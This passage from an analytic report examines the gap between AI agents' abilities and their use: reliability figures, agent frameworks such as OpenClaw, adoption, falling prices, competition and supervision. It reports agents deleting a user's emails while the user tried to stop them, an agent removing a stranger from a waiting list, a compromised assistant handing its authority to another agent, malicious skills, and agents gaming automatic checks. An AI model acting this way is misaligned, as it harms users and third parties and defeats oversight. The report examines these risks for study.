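None of these measures separates work AI could do reliably from work it can do only sometimes. The best evidence on that comes from inside AI companies, where reluctance to use agents explains little of the gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November figures for its own research. Without human help, agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded in 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed in 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

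Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares results of this kind with benchmarks. At an 80 per cent success rate, Naam's figures put the horizon at roughly 12 minutes in OpenAI's own work and 9 minutes in Google's. Benchmarks imply more than six hours for the same models, which is 33 times as long as OpenAI's result and 41 times as long as Google's.

These ratios probably exaggerate the difference. Naam did not measure the benchmark horizons directly but inferred them from the models' scores on a general index of ability. Some real assignments may also be impossible, for example because a file is missing. If 15 per cent of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed in 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. This can make its 80 per cent horizon far shorter, even though it is just as good at the tasks that can be done.

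If the benchmarks imply an 80 per cent success rate on tasks of about six hours, agents should complete at least 80 of every 100 tasks lasting two to four hours. In real work, OpenAI's agents completed 46 without help. On these figures, their unaided success rate was about two fifths lower than the benchmarks suggest.

In the earlier illustration, where AI could do 100 units of work and people gave it 20, this would leave about 58 units that AI can complete alone. The gap of 80 units would then consist of about 38 units of unused ability and 42 of unreliable ability. The split depends on how much a firm already delegates. A firm that uses no AI has 58 units of unused ability, while one that already delegates 50 units has only 8. In both cases, the other 42 units of the gap are work that AI can't yet do unaided.

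So unreliability probably accounts for most of the remaining gap at AI companies, and unused ability for somewhat more than half of the gap at firms that have barely started using AI. This is a rough estimate from one company's research tasks, and agents may do better on routine office work. It may also overrate agents, because an owner who can't predict which tasks will succeed has to check them all. METR found that GPT-5 was partly predictable on tasks close to its horizon, always succeeding on about a third of them, always failing on another third and giving varying results on the rest.

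Firms can also use the unreliable part of AI's ability now, but only if people supervise the work. OpenAI's September report found that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. If a firm delegates the same tasks without supervision, the volume of AI work rises just as quickly, but more of it goes wrong.

### Is the gap widening?

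At METR's current rate, horizons double every 3.6 months and so grow about tenfold in a year. Turn lengths are in a different unit, but the growth rates can be compared. The longest Claude Code turns grew about 1.8-fold in the three months to January 2026, which is also how much horizons grow in three months at that rate. The heaviest users roughly kept pace with the models over that period, but their longest turns then shortened while the models kept improving.

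Inside the AI companies, use seems to have grown faster than ability, so the gap there has probably narrowed. OpenAI reports that median Codex output in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. A horizon doubling every 3.6 months would grow about fourfold over those seven months. Output tends to overstate use, because an agent can produce more text without achieving more, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

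Among other programmers, agents are spreading fast but more slowly than horizons are lengthening. According to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, the share of projects with agent activity on the code-sharing site GitHub had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Codex has also spread beyond programming. Its individual users who are not developers increased 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026, though from a very small base, and the count includes those who use it for any kind of task.

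The gap is almost certainly widening for most people and firms when AI's ability is measured by benchmarks, but more slowly, if at all, when it is measured by the work AI does dependably. Naam found that between June and October, OpenAI's in-house time horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than in extrapolations from METR's chart. Much of the apparent growth in the overhang may therefore be ability that works on tests but not yet in office work.

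There is too little data to say confidently how large the gap is outside software. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Anthropic thinks trust in agents may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, because checking an agent's work there can take as much expertise as doing it. If so, the gap in those fields will stay wide for longer than it did in programming, and the people qualified to supervise the agents will be those whose work the agents take over.

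## Whether new agent software can close the gap suddenly

A new agent framework can increase AI use without a new model. Developers have released many frameworks since 2023, and users adopted some within weeks. The first to become famous hardly worked, but later ones changed how programmers work and gave AI systems wide control over many personal computers.

### How a framework turns a model into an agent

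A language model only takes in and produces text, so a framework carries out the actions. The framework sends the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model outputs a plan or a call to one of the tools. The framework carries out the call, for example by running a program, and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or a question for the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that one prompt to Claude Code set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

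Tools let a model affect things outside the conversation. OpenClaw is a free assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It packages tools as "skills", which are mainly written instructions for a kind of task. *VeriGrey* (2026), a study of weaknesses in agents, reports that an OpenClaw agent reads the descriptions of its skills and picks one that suits the request. The second most downloaded skill allowed agents to find and install more skills by themselves, so an agent's abilities can grow after its owner has set it up.

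A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the framework also gives it memory by saving notes and transcripts and putting the relevant parts back into the prompt. The framework's permission settings determine which files and accounts the agent can reach and which actions need a person's approval. Some frameworks can also start helper agents for separate parts of the job. One person can then have ten tasks under way at once, but is still the only person checking them.

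A new framework can greatly increase what a model achieves without changing the model. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the job. The agent succeeds in 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, of attempts. Now suppose a new framework tests each step, catches 80 per cent of the mistakes and lets the model retry those steps once. The chance that a step ends up wrong falls from 5 per cent to 0.05 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 1.2 per cent. The agent then completes the job 79 per cent of the time.

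One such improvement can reach many models at once. *The Agency Overhang* pointed out in 2023 that developers were building their frameworks to accept any model. OpenClaw can run on Claude, OpenAI's models or several Chinese ones, so a better version improves all of them as soon as users update.

This is a problem for safety testing. *The Agency Overhang* argues that thorough tests of a model alone can't establish that it is safe, because it might show dangerous abilities inside a powerful framework. In the example above, an evaluator using the old framework would have recorded a success rate of 36 per cent, which would later have more than doubled with no new model to test. Evaluators such as METR now test models as agents with tools, which partly solves the problem, but they can only use frameworks that exist at the time. If a model proves dangerous in a later framework, a company that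 runs it on its own servers can restrict access, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

The post also raised the possibility that a model good at programming could write better frameworks for itself. That would take little computing power, so limits on large training runs would not prevent it. In 2023, the post predicted little gain from this because models were far worse than human programmers, but that reason mostly no longer applies.

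### AutoGPT spread before it worked

AutoGPT appeared soon after GPT-4, in the spring of 2023. It had GPT-4 repeatedly write its own next prompt, with separate steps for planning, keeping notes and judging the last result. The public could try it immediately, and within a day, according to *The Agency Overhang*, someone had told it to cause as much destruction and suffering as possible. Others were already trying to make it improve its own software.

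The models of the time were too weak for either experiment to get far. A reader who had tested AutoGPT commented that it got stuck in loops, but expected small refinements and a model that could take in a few times more text to fix this. That was too optimistic, since by Thompson's dating agents took off only in late November 2025, more than two and a half years after GPT-4's release.

The same arithmetic shows why the framework could not make up for a weaker model. If the model gets each step right 80 per cent of the time and catches only 40 per cent of its mistakes, checking and retrying raises its success rate on the 20-step job from about 1 per cent to 5 per cent. The agent would still fail too often to be useful for real work. Much of the apparent overhang in 2023 was therefore ability that the models did not yet have.

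AutoGPT shows how quickly people can start using new agent software. They tried it as soon as it was available, before anyone had studied it, and some gave it malicious instructions. If a framework did work, people would probably try it at least as quickly.

### Coding agents from late 2025

Thompson dates the take-off of agents to Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5, but he gives most of the credit to changes in Claude Code, the framework around the model, which he says made it "suddenly dramatically more useful". If he is right, this is a clear case of use rising because of a framework. But he doesn't compare the new model in the old framework with the old model in the new one, so his account can't separate the two causes. The arithmetic above suggests that both mattered, since good checks help a strong model much more than a weak one.

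Thompson later tried to build his own framework and found it possible but very difficult. Good frameworks may therefore be rarer than the simplicity of the basic loop suggests. This would slow adoption only a little, because a single good framework can serve millions of people.

Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent, according to Anthropic's records. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14 to 21 per cent, and data analysis and writing together grew from about 10 to 20 per cent. The shift towards operating software makes supervision harder because a change to a running system takes effect immediately, whereas a colleague can review a change to a program before its release.

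Coding agents are also spreading to people who are not programmers. Outside software, managers, salespeople and lawyers were the fastest-growing groups of users. In sessions that produced code, people in other occupations achieved a verified success, such as a passing test, 29 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for software workers. Knowledge of the task mattered more than occupation. Across all sessions, novices at the task achieved verified success only 15 per cent of the time, about half the rate of more knowledgeable users. Many of the people who can now most easily start using agents may therefore be poorly placed to check their work. The study also leaves out sessions with no person taking part, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. Those sessions most need other forms of supervision.

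Slow human decisions can't delay the spread of agents that people acquire without deciding to. Some developers acquired one this way in an attack on Cline, a coding assistant. Krebs on Security (2026) described how the compromised assistant passed its authority to a separate agent. A blog that Krebs quoted said the developer had "never evaluated, never configured, and never consented to" that agent.

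### How fast OpenClaw spread

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw, which he called a weekend project, under another name in November 2025. When he announced its present name at the end of January, it had more than 100,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on GitHub, and its site had drawn two million visitors in one week. Fortune (2026) put the total at more than 145,000 stars by early February and called it a record. Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026) reported that by 19 April the project was claiming more than three million users.

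These figures probably exaggerate how much people used OpenClaw. A star takes one click, and the number of users is the project's own claim. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that a developer built with OpenClaw, shows how such totals can mislead. Krebs on Security reported that in less than a week it had more than 1.5 million registered agents, which had posted more than 100,000 messages. That is about one message for every 15 agents, so most had probably never posted.

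*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) offers firmer evidence from ClawHub, the public registry where people share skills for OpenClaw. The registry grew from 33,399 skills on 20 March to 65,175 on 22 June, an increase of 95 per cent in 91 days. Growth then slowed from about 350 skills a day to about 130 over the next three weeks. Of the skills listed in June, 26,229 dated from March. If each took half an hour to review, checking them as they arrived would have required about 80 full-time reviewers. By May, new skills were arriving at a fraction of the peak rate, and most of those reviewers would have had little to check.

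In China, OpenClaw's popularity spread well beyond programmers, and people called using it "raising a lobster". *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) described people queuing to have it installed on their laptops. Caixin's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026) reported that several local governments offered money to support projects of this kind.

### What users let it reach

An assistant that books restaurants and answers messages needs access to the accounts involved. A writer for Cisco (2026) who wanted to control OpenClaw through Apple's Messages found that the setup required full disk access and permission to operate the app. The writer compared granting these to handing over "a master key" and paused the installation. OpenClaw can also act without a new request, for example by checking a calendar every morning. Every's beginner's guide, *OpenClaw*, therefore advises users to decide which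 sources the agent may read and which actions need approval.

A user who changes no settings gets very little protection. In its security guide, OpenClaw explains that by default the agent runs commands on the user's computer without asking for approval, and that this is intentional. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* adds that sandboxing, which confines the agent to an isolated part of the system, is off by default. The developers designed these settings for one trusted person using their own assistant. They warn that no setup is perfectly secure and advise starting with the least access that works, but users have to restrict the agent's access themselves.

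Claude Code users tend to give up manual approval gradually, over hundreds of sessions, as their trust grows. A new OpenClaw user who accepts the defaults delegates fully on the first day, so software like OpenClaw could close the gap faster.

### What went wrong

Many users left their assistants reachable from the open internet. The security company Censys had found more than 21,000 exposed installations by 31 January, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenClaw and the hidden dangers of agentic AI* reported that a later scan by Bitdefender found more than 135,000, many of them on default settings. The two companies may have counted differently, so the growth between the scans is uncertain. Exposed installations may also still be protected. OpenClaw's documentation now describes a default that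 accepts connections only from the user's own machine, which should reduce the problem for new users.

Criminals used the registry as well. In February the security company Koi found 341 malicious skills, according to *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026). *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more in June, including two that installed programs for stealing data from Apple computers. An agent with access to email and passwords is an attractive target even without a malicious skill. ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* describes malware that copies the assistant's configuration files and keys from an infected computer, which could let a thief take over the accounts the assistant uses.

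Xiong and Zhang tested whether the registry's automatic scanners could find suspicious skills. Three scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all of them had checked. Two human reviewers then judged 180 skills, chosen to represent a pool of 276 whose files the researchers could match exactly. The best scanner had flagged 61 per cent of the skills the reviewers thought needed a closer look, and the worst had flagged 22 per cent. The reviewers also thought that about a quarter of the skills no scanner had flagged needed a closer look. These rates apply to a small pool, and a skill that needs a closer look isn't necessarily malicious. Users had left neither a star nor a comment on about 78 per cent of skills, and 85 per cent of the skills the researchers could read contained signs of privileged actions, such as running commands or using the network.

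Agents also caused harm without an attacker. ThaiCERT mentions a Meta employee working on AI security who could not stop OpenClaw from deleting many emails. In August, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) described an agent that removed another person from a waiting list. Unlike the owner of the inbox, that person had not chosen to install the software.

Agents can remain dangerous after people lose interest in them. A security specialist told VentureBeat that organisations try out an agent, lose interest and leave it running with its passwords intact. The number of agents that need supervision would therefore fall less than interest in OpenClaw.

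### What the authorities did

The Dutch data protection authority issued a formal warning on 12 February, about two weeks after the surge began. PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse* reports that the authority cited the risks of data breaches, account takeovers and remote access by outsiders.

China went further in March. Its national computer emergency team warned on 10 March that attackers could take full control of OpenClaw because of its extensive permissions and weak default settings. The next day, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026), the industry ministry's vulnerability database published a list of "six dos and six don'ts", which included limiting the software's exposure to the internet and giving it only the permissions it needs. Government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices against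 installing it on office devices. Several had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) adds that some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company's network.

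The authorities responded within weeks, which is fast for public bodies, but most of their measures were advice, and the binding ones covered state offices and banks, not homes or small private firms. The registry nearly doubled after the Chinese warnings. Xiong and Zhang's figures don't show who was adding skills or where they lived, so the warnings may have worked in the institutions they were meant for while having little effect on the registry's total.

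### A jump in users and slow growth in trust

Thompson describes a jump in late 2025, while Anthropic's records show the longest Claude Code turns growing smoothly over the same period. Both can be right, because total autonomous activity depends on how long the agent works in a turn and how many people use it, and the records don't measure the number of users.

Suppose the number of users doubles every month. New users let an agent work without manual approval in 20 per cent of their sessions, and that share rises by two percentage points with each month of experience. Half of all users have just joined, a quarter joined a month earlier, an eighth the month before that, and so on. Their average experience is therefore one month, and the average share of sessions without approval is 22 per cent. The average stays at 22 per cent while the doubling continues, even though every user is becoming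 more trusting. If every user runs the same number of sessions each month, the number of sessions without approval doubles monthly and is 64 times as high after half a year.

When new users stop arriving, the average begins to rise by two points a month and reaches 42 per cent after ten months. A company that tracked only this average would see no change during the rush and a steady rise after it. Individual users would not notice a sudden change either, because their own habits change slowly throughout. People who deal with the total, such as a firm's security team or the managers of a skills registry, would see the jump.

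Use of OpenClaw grew faster than its developers' capacity to check it, which met this report's definition of sudden closure on a small scale. Steinberger wrote in January that the project had grown far beyond what he could maintain alone and that he was still looking for ways to pay other maintainers. In March, by Xiong and Zhang's count, users and contributors filed 11,211 problem reports or requests and proposed 16,859 code changes.

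The scale was small. Three million users, if the claim is right, are about 0.4 per cent of the 700 million people who were using the leading AI systems every week in early 2026. The timing is more worrying. OpenClaw had been public for two months when its popularity surged in late January, so neither its first release nor the arrival of Opus 4.5 can have been the immediate trigger. The trigger was probably publicity, since Moltbook became famous in the same days. A sudden closure requires many people to change their separate decisions together, and a fashion can thus bring that about without an advance in AI at that moment.

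### Where agent software could spread suddenly

OpenClaw cost nothing, ran on equipment that people already owned and had broad permissions from the start. It was harder to install than one might expect from its popularity. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, called its adoption "incredible" partly because it took effort to set up. In China, other people installed it for users. The version released in August was faster to install. Easy installation therefore lets more people join a rush to adopt a product, but a sufficiently attractive product can start one without it.

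The lack of a purchasing decision probably matters more. A company that buys software can have its lawyers and security staff check it first, which takes time, but an employee can install a free program on a laptop without asking them. LeMagIT's *Meilleures pratiques de sécurité OpenClaw pour les RSSI*, written for heads of security, acknowledges that employees may adopt OpenClaw even without permission.

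The broader an agent's default permissions, the more risk each new user adds. With stricter defaults, the number of users might still rise quickly, but their agents' freedom would grow gradually, as it has with Claude Code. Developers could make this change easily. OpenClaw's developers already publish a restrictive configuration under the heading "Hardened baseline in 60 seconds", and could make something like it the default. The assistant would then be less useful on the first day. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly said in Scientific American's *OpenClaw* that agents' value requires "punching holes through every boundary we spent decades building".

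Software development comes closest to meeting all the conditions, since programmers often choose their own tools and already have permission to run commands. Freelancers and small businesses meet them too, because the person who wants the agent is usually the one who has to approve it, though they are less likely to have anyone who can supervise it. Sales, marketing and general office work meet the conditions where employees can install programs on their computers, but much less where the employer controls every device.

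Most banks, government agencies and hospitals are unlikely to adopt new agent software suddenly, because an agent needs approval before it can touch their main systems, and regulators can ask questions. In *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks*, Constantin (2026) reported in October that supervisors were asking banks about their agents and their plans for recovering from cyberattacks. Sudden adoption is even less likely in factories, because downloading free software doesn't rebuild a production line.

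Even a strict approval process can't stop a hospital administrator from forwarding a spreadsheet to a home computer where an agent reads every incoming email.

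## Whether falling prices and competition can close the gap suddenly

OpenClaw spread through publicity, which is hard to forecast. Price puts more regular pressure on firms to adopt AI, because a price cut reaches every possible customer at once. A firm that ignores trends may still give a task to AI once doing so costs less than the task is worth, and its rivals may then have to do the same.

### When a lower price produces a jump

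A firm's threshold is the most it would pay to have AI do a task. The firm adopts AI when the full cost, including the AI, setup, checking and the expected damage from mistakes, falls below that threshold. As the cost falls, firms therefore adopt in order from the highest threshold to the lowest. The speed of adoption depends on how fast the cost falls and how many firms have thresholds near the current cost.

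Suppose the full cost falls 13-fold a year, and each firm adopts once the cost drops below its threshold. If the thresholds range from 100 dollars down to one cent, with equal numbers of firms in each tenfold range, about 28 per cent of the firms adopt each year, and all of them have adopted after about three years and seven months. But if every threshold lies between two dollars and one dollar, all the firms adopt within about 14 weeks of the cost reaching two dollars. The cost falls at the same rate in both cases, so the jump in the second case comes only from the clustering of thresholds.

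Similar firms have similar cost thresholds for adopting AI. Call centres in the same country pay similar wages for similar calls, so AI becomes worth using for most of them at about the same cost. Thresholds probably vary more in law, where one contract may be worth thousands of times as much as another.

For many tasks, AI is already cheap enough that its price no longer limits its use. Suppose an expert who charges 60 dollars an hour takes 20 minutes to answer a scientific question, and an AI system answers it for 30 cents. The expert's answer costs 20 dollars, about 67 times as much. A firm that still asks the expert must have a reason other than price, such as doubts about the AI's answer or a rule against using it, and a further price cut wouldn't remove that reason. Reasons like these probably explain much of the overhang in medicine and law. Price cuts matter more for tasks that were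 never worth paying a person to do, such as reading every email a company receives, and for jobs where an agent makes hundreds of attempts.

### How fast prices are falling

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, by Roodman and Bye (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year across five benchmarks. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at doctoral level, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

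That example is a 725-fold fall in 18 months, while a rate of 13-fold a year would give only about 47-fold over the same period. The cost of a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. A sudden drop in cost is therefore more likely for new abilities than for older ones that firms have left unused for years.

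Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall by combining 21,024 posted prices with a scale of model capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the list price per token for a given capability fell about 40 per cent a year. Other ways of handling the errors in the scale gave falls of 29 to 59 per cent. Zhu estimated prices across the whole market, while Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest price for reaching a given score, which customers get only if they keep switching models. Models already on sale got only about 7 per cent cheaper a year. At Zhu's main rate, the firms with thresholds between one and two dollars would take 16 months to adopt instead of 14 weeks.

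Prices fell unevenly. Half of the total decline in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models entered the market. A sudden drop like this can make many uses of AI worth paying for at once, even if the average yearly decline is modest.

Estimates of the price decline also vary widely between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. Some of the decline may not last. Nils Lehr, replying to Roodman and Bye, pointed out that AI companies have been making large losses, so investors may be paying for part of it.

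### The cost of an agent's whole task

An agent may read hundreds of files, run programs and start again when something fails, so it can use many more tokens than a model answering a single benchmark question. The AI cost of its task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. If the price falls by 40 per cent and the agent uses five times as many tokens, the task costs three times as much.

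Agents have been using more computation. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, report that long tasks with many steps now dominate the traffic of companies that run models for customers. The extra tokens may be worth paying for if the agent finishes a longer job, but they mean that a lower price per answer doesn't necessarily make the work cheaper.

Zhu also tried to measure the price of completed tasks, but could not tell whether it was rising or falling. Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, taken in the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to all the earlier months. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article called the cost of retries, verification and human approval "the price of trust", and expected it to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

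### How cheap AI squeezes out checking

Suppose a task requires $10 of AI and $4 of human review, and the AI becomes 13 times cheaper each year while the reviewer's pay stays the same.

| | AI | Human review | Total | Review as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $10.00 | $4.00 | $14.00 | 29% |
| After one 13-fold fall | $0.77 | $4.00 | $4.77 | 84% |
| After two 13-fold falls | $0.06 | $4.00 | $4.06 | 99% |

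Today a manager who wants to save money would start by cutting the AI bill. After two price falls, review is almost the only cost left to cut, and dropping it would let the same budget pay for about 69 times as many tasks.

A lower AI price isn't a good reason to stop reviewing, though it is a temptation. Review is worth 4 dollars if it prevents more than 4 dollars of expected damage, whatever the AI costs. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 5 per cent of tasks, a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the mistakes, and each mistake costs 200 dollars. Review then prevents an average of 8 dollars of damage per task, so a careful firm would keep it in every row of the table.

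The larger effect is on work that firms would not have given to AI before. Suppose a task is worth 2 dollars, and a mistake costs 10 dollars and again happens 5 per cent of the time. At today's price nobody would use AI for it. After two price falls, the AI costs 6 cents and the expected damage is 50 cents, so the firm makes a profit of 1.44 dollars if it skips review. Reviewing every result would turn that profit into a loss. The firm will therefore do the work unreviewed or not at all, so cheaper AI can lead to a great deal of unchecked work even if every manager calculates correctly.

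A million such tasks would produce 50,000 mistakes. Each would be minor for the firm, but the calculation leaves out harm to customers or other companies when the firm doesn't have to pay for it.

Reviewing a sample of one task in ten would cost an average of 40 cents per task and still leave a profit of about a dollar on each. It would miss most individual mistakes, but it could reveal that the agent had begun making many more of them. Automated review would also get cheaper as the agents did, but agents tend to game automatic checks, which limits how far a firm could rely on it.

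### Computing capacity as a brake

If falling prices increased demand everywhere at once, the world would not have enough chips to meet it. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

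Demand for AI seems to be growing faster than the capacity to run it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. The demand figure is uncertain because it is based on how many tokens Google and other companies process, and those tokens could come from large or small models.

A shortage of computing power raises prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, published in May 2026, reports that the cost of renting a graphics processor for an hour had risen by about 30 per cent so far that year. Anthropic lowered its customers' usage limits at peak times. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage, customers who can pay more will keep using the best models while everyday users move to smaller ones. Some work might therefore shift to weaker models, whose results may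 need more checking.

Suppliers can't expand computing capacity quickly. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to 56 billion dollars on expansion in 2026, and that customers were still asking for more. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, identify high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck in producing AI hardware, and add that slow construction of data centres could delay the hardware's use. In November the International Energy Agency said that delays in connecting data centres to the electricity grid and shortages of power equipment were also limiting their growth.

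Even so, limits on computing capacity would not slow growth enough to prevent a dangerous surge. In the earlier illustration, AI use rose fivefold in a year, from 20 units to 100, and unsupervised work peaked at 60 units. If computing capacity limited growth to 4.6-fold a year, the same rise would take slightly more than a year. At 3.4-fold, it would take about 16 months, and unsupervised work would still peak at about 55 units.

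The limit is also looser for work that doesn't need the best model, which includes much of the existing overhang. Suppose that each year a smaller model can do the previous year's work with a third of the computation, and capacity to run agents grows 4.6-fold. The world's chips could then handle about 14 times as much of that work each year. So after any spare capacity runs out, total use of the best models could grow perhaps three- to fivefold a year, and simpler uses considerably faster.

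Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Li's estimate that chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on the most capable models, or almost two billion on cheaper ones. Running nonstop, the agents on the most capable models would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees. If one person could watch ten agents at a time, supervising even 30 million agents around the clock would take about 13 million full-time employees. Stewart calls the demand for so many agents an open question.

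A sector's use of computing capacity can grow much faster than the total supply if the sector takes a larger share. If world capacity quadruples in a year while a sector's share rises from 2 to 20 per cent, the sector's use grows 40-fold. Something like this is happening inside the AI companies. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay. A few thousand people can increase their use that quickly because they start with a tiny share of the world's computing capacity, which no supplier could double every month.

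The companies still have some room to do this. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic began with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and grew a third faster than the total, they would hold about 80 per cent within five years. After that, their growth would depend on how fast the whole industry could build. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

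Programming is well placed to get capacity first, because the work is valuable enough to justify high prices. A shortage could therefore make adoption more uneven, with use surging in software and changing little in fields that can't pay as much.

### How one firm's adoption changes its rivals' choice

Suppose two insurers compete for the same customers, and each can use either staff or AI agents to settle claims. The table shows invented figures for one insurer's yearly profit, in millions of dollars. The same figures apply to the other insurer.

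| This insurer's choice | Profit if its rival uses staff | Profit if its rival uses agents |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10 | 6 |
| Agents, at today's price | 9 | 8 |
| Agents, after AI gets cheaper | 10.5 | 9.5 |

Suppose two competing insurers can each use staff or AI agents. If one uses staff, the other earns 10 with staff and 9 with agents at today's price, because setting up the agents and paying for their mistakes costs more than they save. If one switches to agents and lowers its premiums, the other earns 6 with staff and 8 with agents. Each insurer therefore keeps using staff until the other switches, and then switches too.

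A small fall in the price of AI can change both insurers' decisions. Suppose it adds $1.5 million to the profit of an insurer that uses agents. Each insurer then earns more by switching, whatever its rival does, so both switch. They end up with $9.5 million each, less than the $10 million they earned when neither used agents, because competition passes most of the savings on to customers. The switch is hard to reverse, because an insurer that went back alone would see its profit drop to $6 million.

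In a larger industry, each decision can set off the next. Suppose the first of ten firms adopts AI whatever the others do, the second adopts once one firm has, the third once two have, and so on. The first adoption then leads to all the others. But if the second firm waits until two others have adopted, the process stops after the first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this effect in 1978, using the example of a crowd that might riot. A survey of the ten firms' attitudes would give almost the same average in both cases, so surveys are a poor way to predict a rush to adopt.

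A chain of adoptions can also be slow. If each firm takes six months to notice what its rivals have done and respond, the chain takes four and a half years to pass through all ten. Competition is therefore more likely to cause sudden change among software companies, which can install an agent in days, than among hospitals.

The same pressure pushes firms to stop checking work. In the example above, a firm that drops the 4-dollar review after two price falls can charge a small fraction of what rivals that keep it charge. Those rivals can keep their customers if buyers quickly notice bad work and leave the firms that sell it. If mistakes take years to appear, buyers can compare only prices.

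### Share prices, announcements and actual use

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model. Within days the chipmaker Nvidia lost about 17 per cent of its market value in one day, as investors worried that cheaper AI would need fewer chips. But demand for computing did not fall. OpenAI alone roughly tripled the power capacity of its data centres during 2025, according to Epoch AI.

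However, the sudden fall in prices doesn't seem to have caused a jump in the use of reasoning models among people who use ChatGPT for free. Fewer than 1 per cent of them chose one on a typical day before OpenAI automated the choice that August. They paid nothing, so a lower price per token gave them no reason to change, while software developers who pay for each token had more to gain.

The rise in agent use in early 2026 is harder to attribute to falling prices. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July, and renting chips became more expensive. Yet Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, and according to Quilici and colleagues, OpenAI's business customers began to spend more on agents than on ChatGPT in April. The timing suggests that better models and agent frameworks started the rise. Low prices probably helped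 it continue, since the lowest price for a given level of performance was still falling.

Software companies' shares also fell in early 2026, when investors feared that agents would replace the programs these companies sell. Investors can all revise their forecasts in an afternoon, but the companies' customers would take longer to switch because they have contracts, stored data and trained staff. The fall may still have encouraged adoption indirectly, because executives have a strong reason to announce an AI plan when their company's shares drop.

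Such announcements are weak evidence of what a company's staff do with AI. Even a budget is only a limit on spending. According to Epoch AI's article on the compute shortage, Apple reportedly allows some engineers up to 300 dollars of tokens a day, enough for about five million output tokens from one of Anthropic's best models at the time. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to around one million output tokens per employee per day. This figure measures actual use, but it doesn't show how much of the work was useful or how much anyone checked. Employees who know that their managers count tokens also have a reason to use more.

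Firms sometimes reverse a decision to adopt AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive acknowledged that the emphasis on cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people for customer service again while keeping the assistant. The reversal came more than a year after the announcement, long enough for many customers to receive worse service. Klarna could find new staff fairly easily, but an insurer that had dismissed the only people who understood its older policies would find it much harder to go back.

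## Whether monitoring and supervision keep up

As AI gets cheaper and competition gets stronger, firms are tempted to stop reviewing the AI's work. In firms that keep reviewing it, each added agent produces more for people to check, and how much more depends on the kind of supervision the firm chooses.

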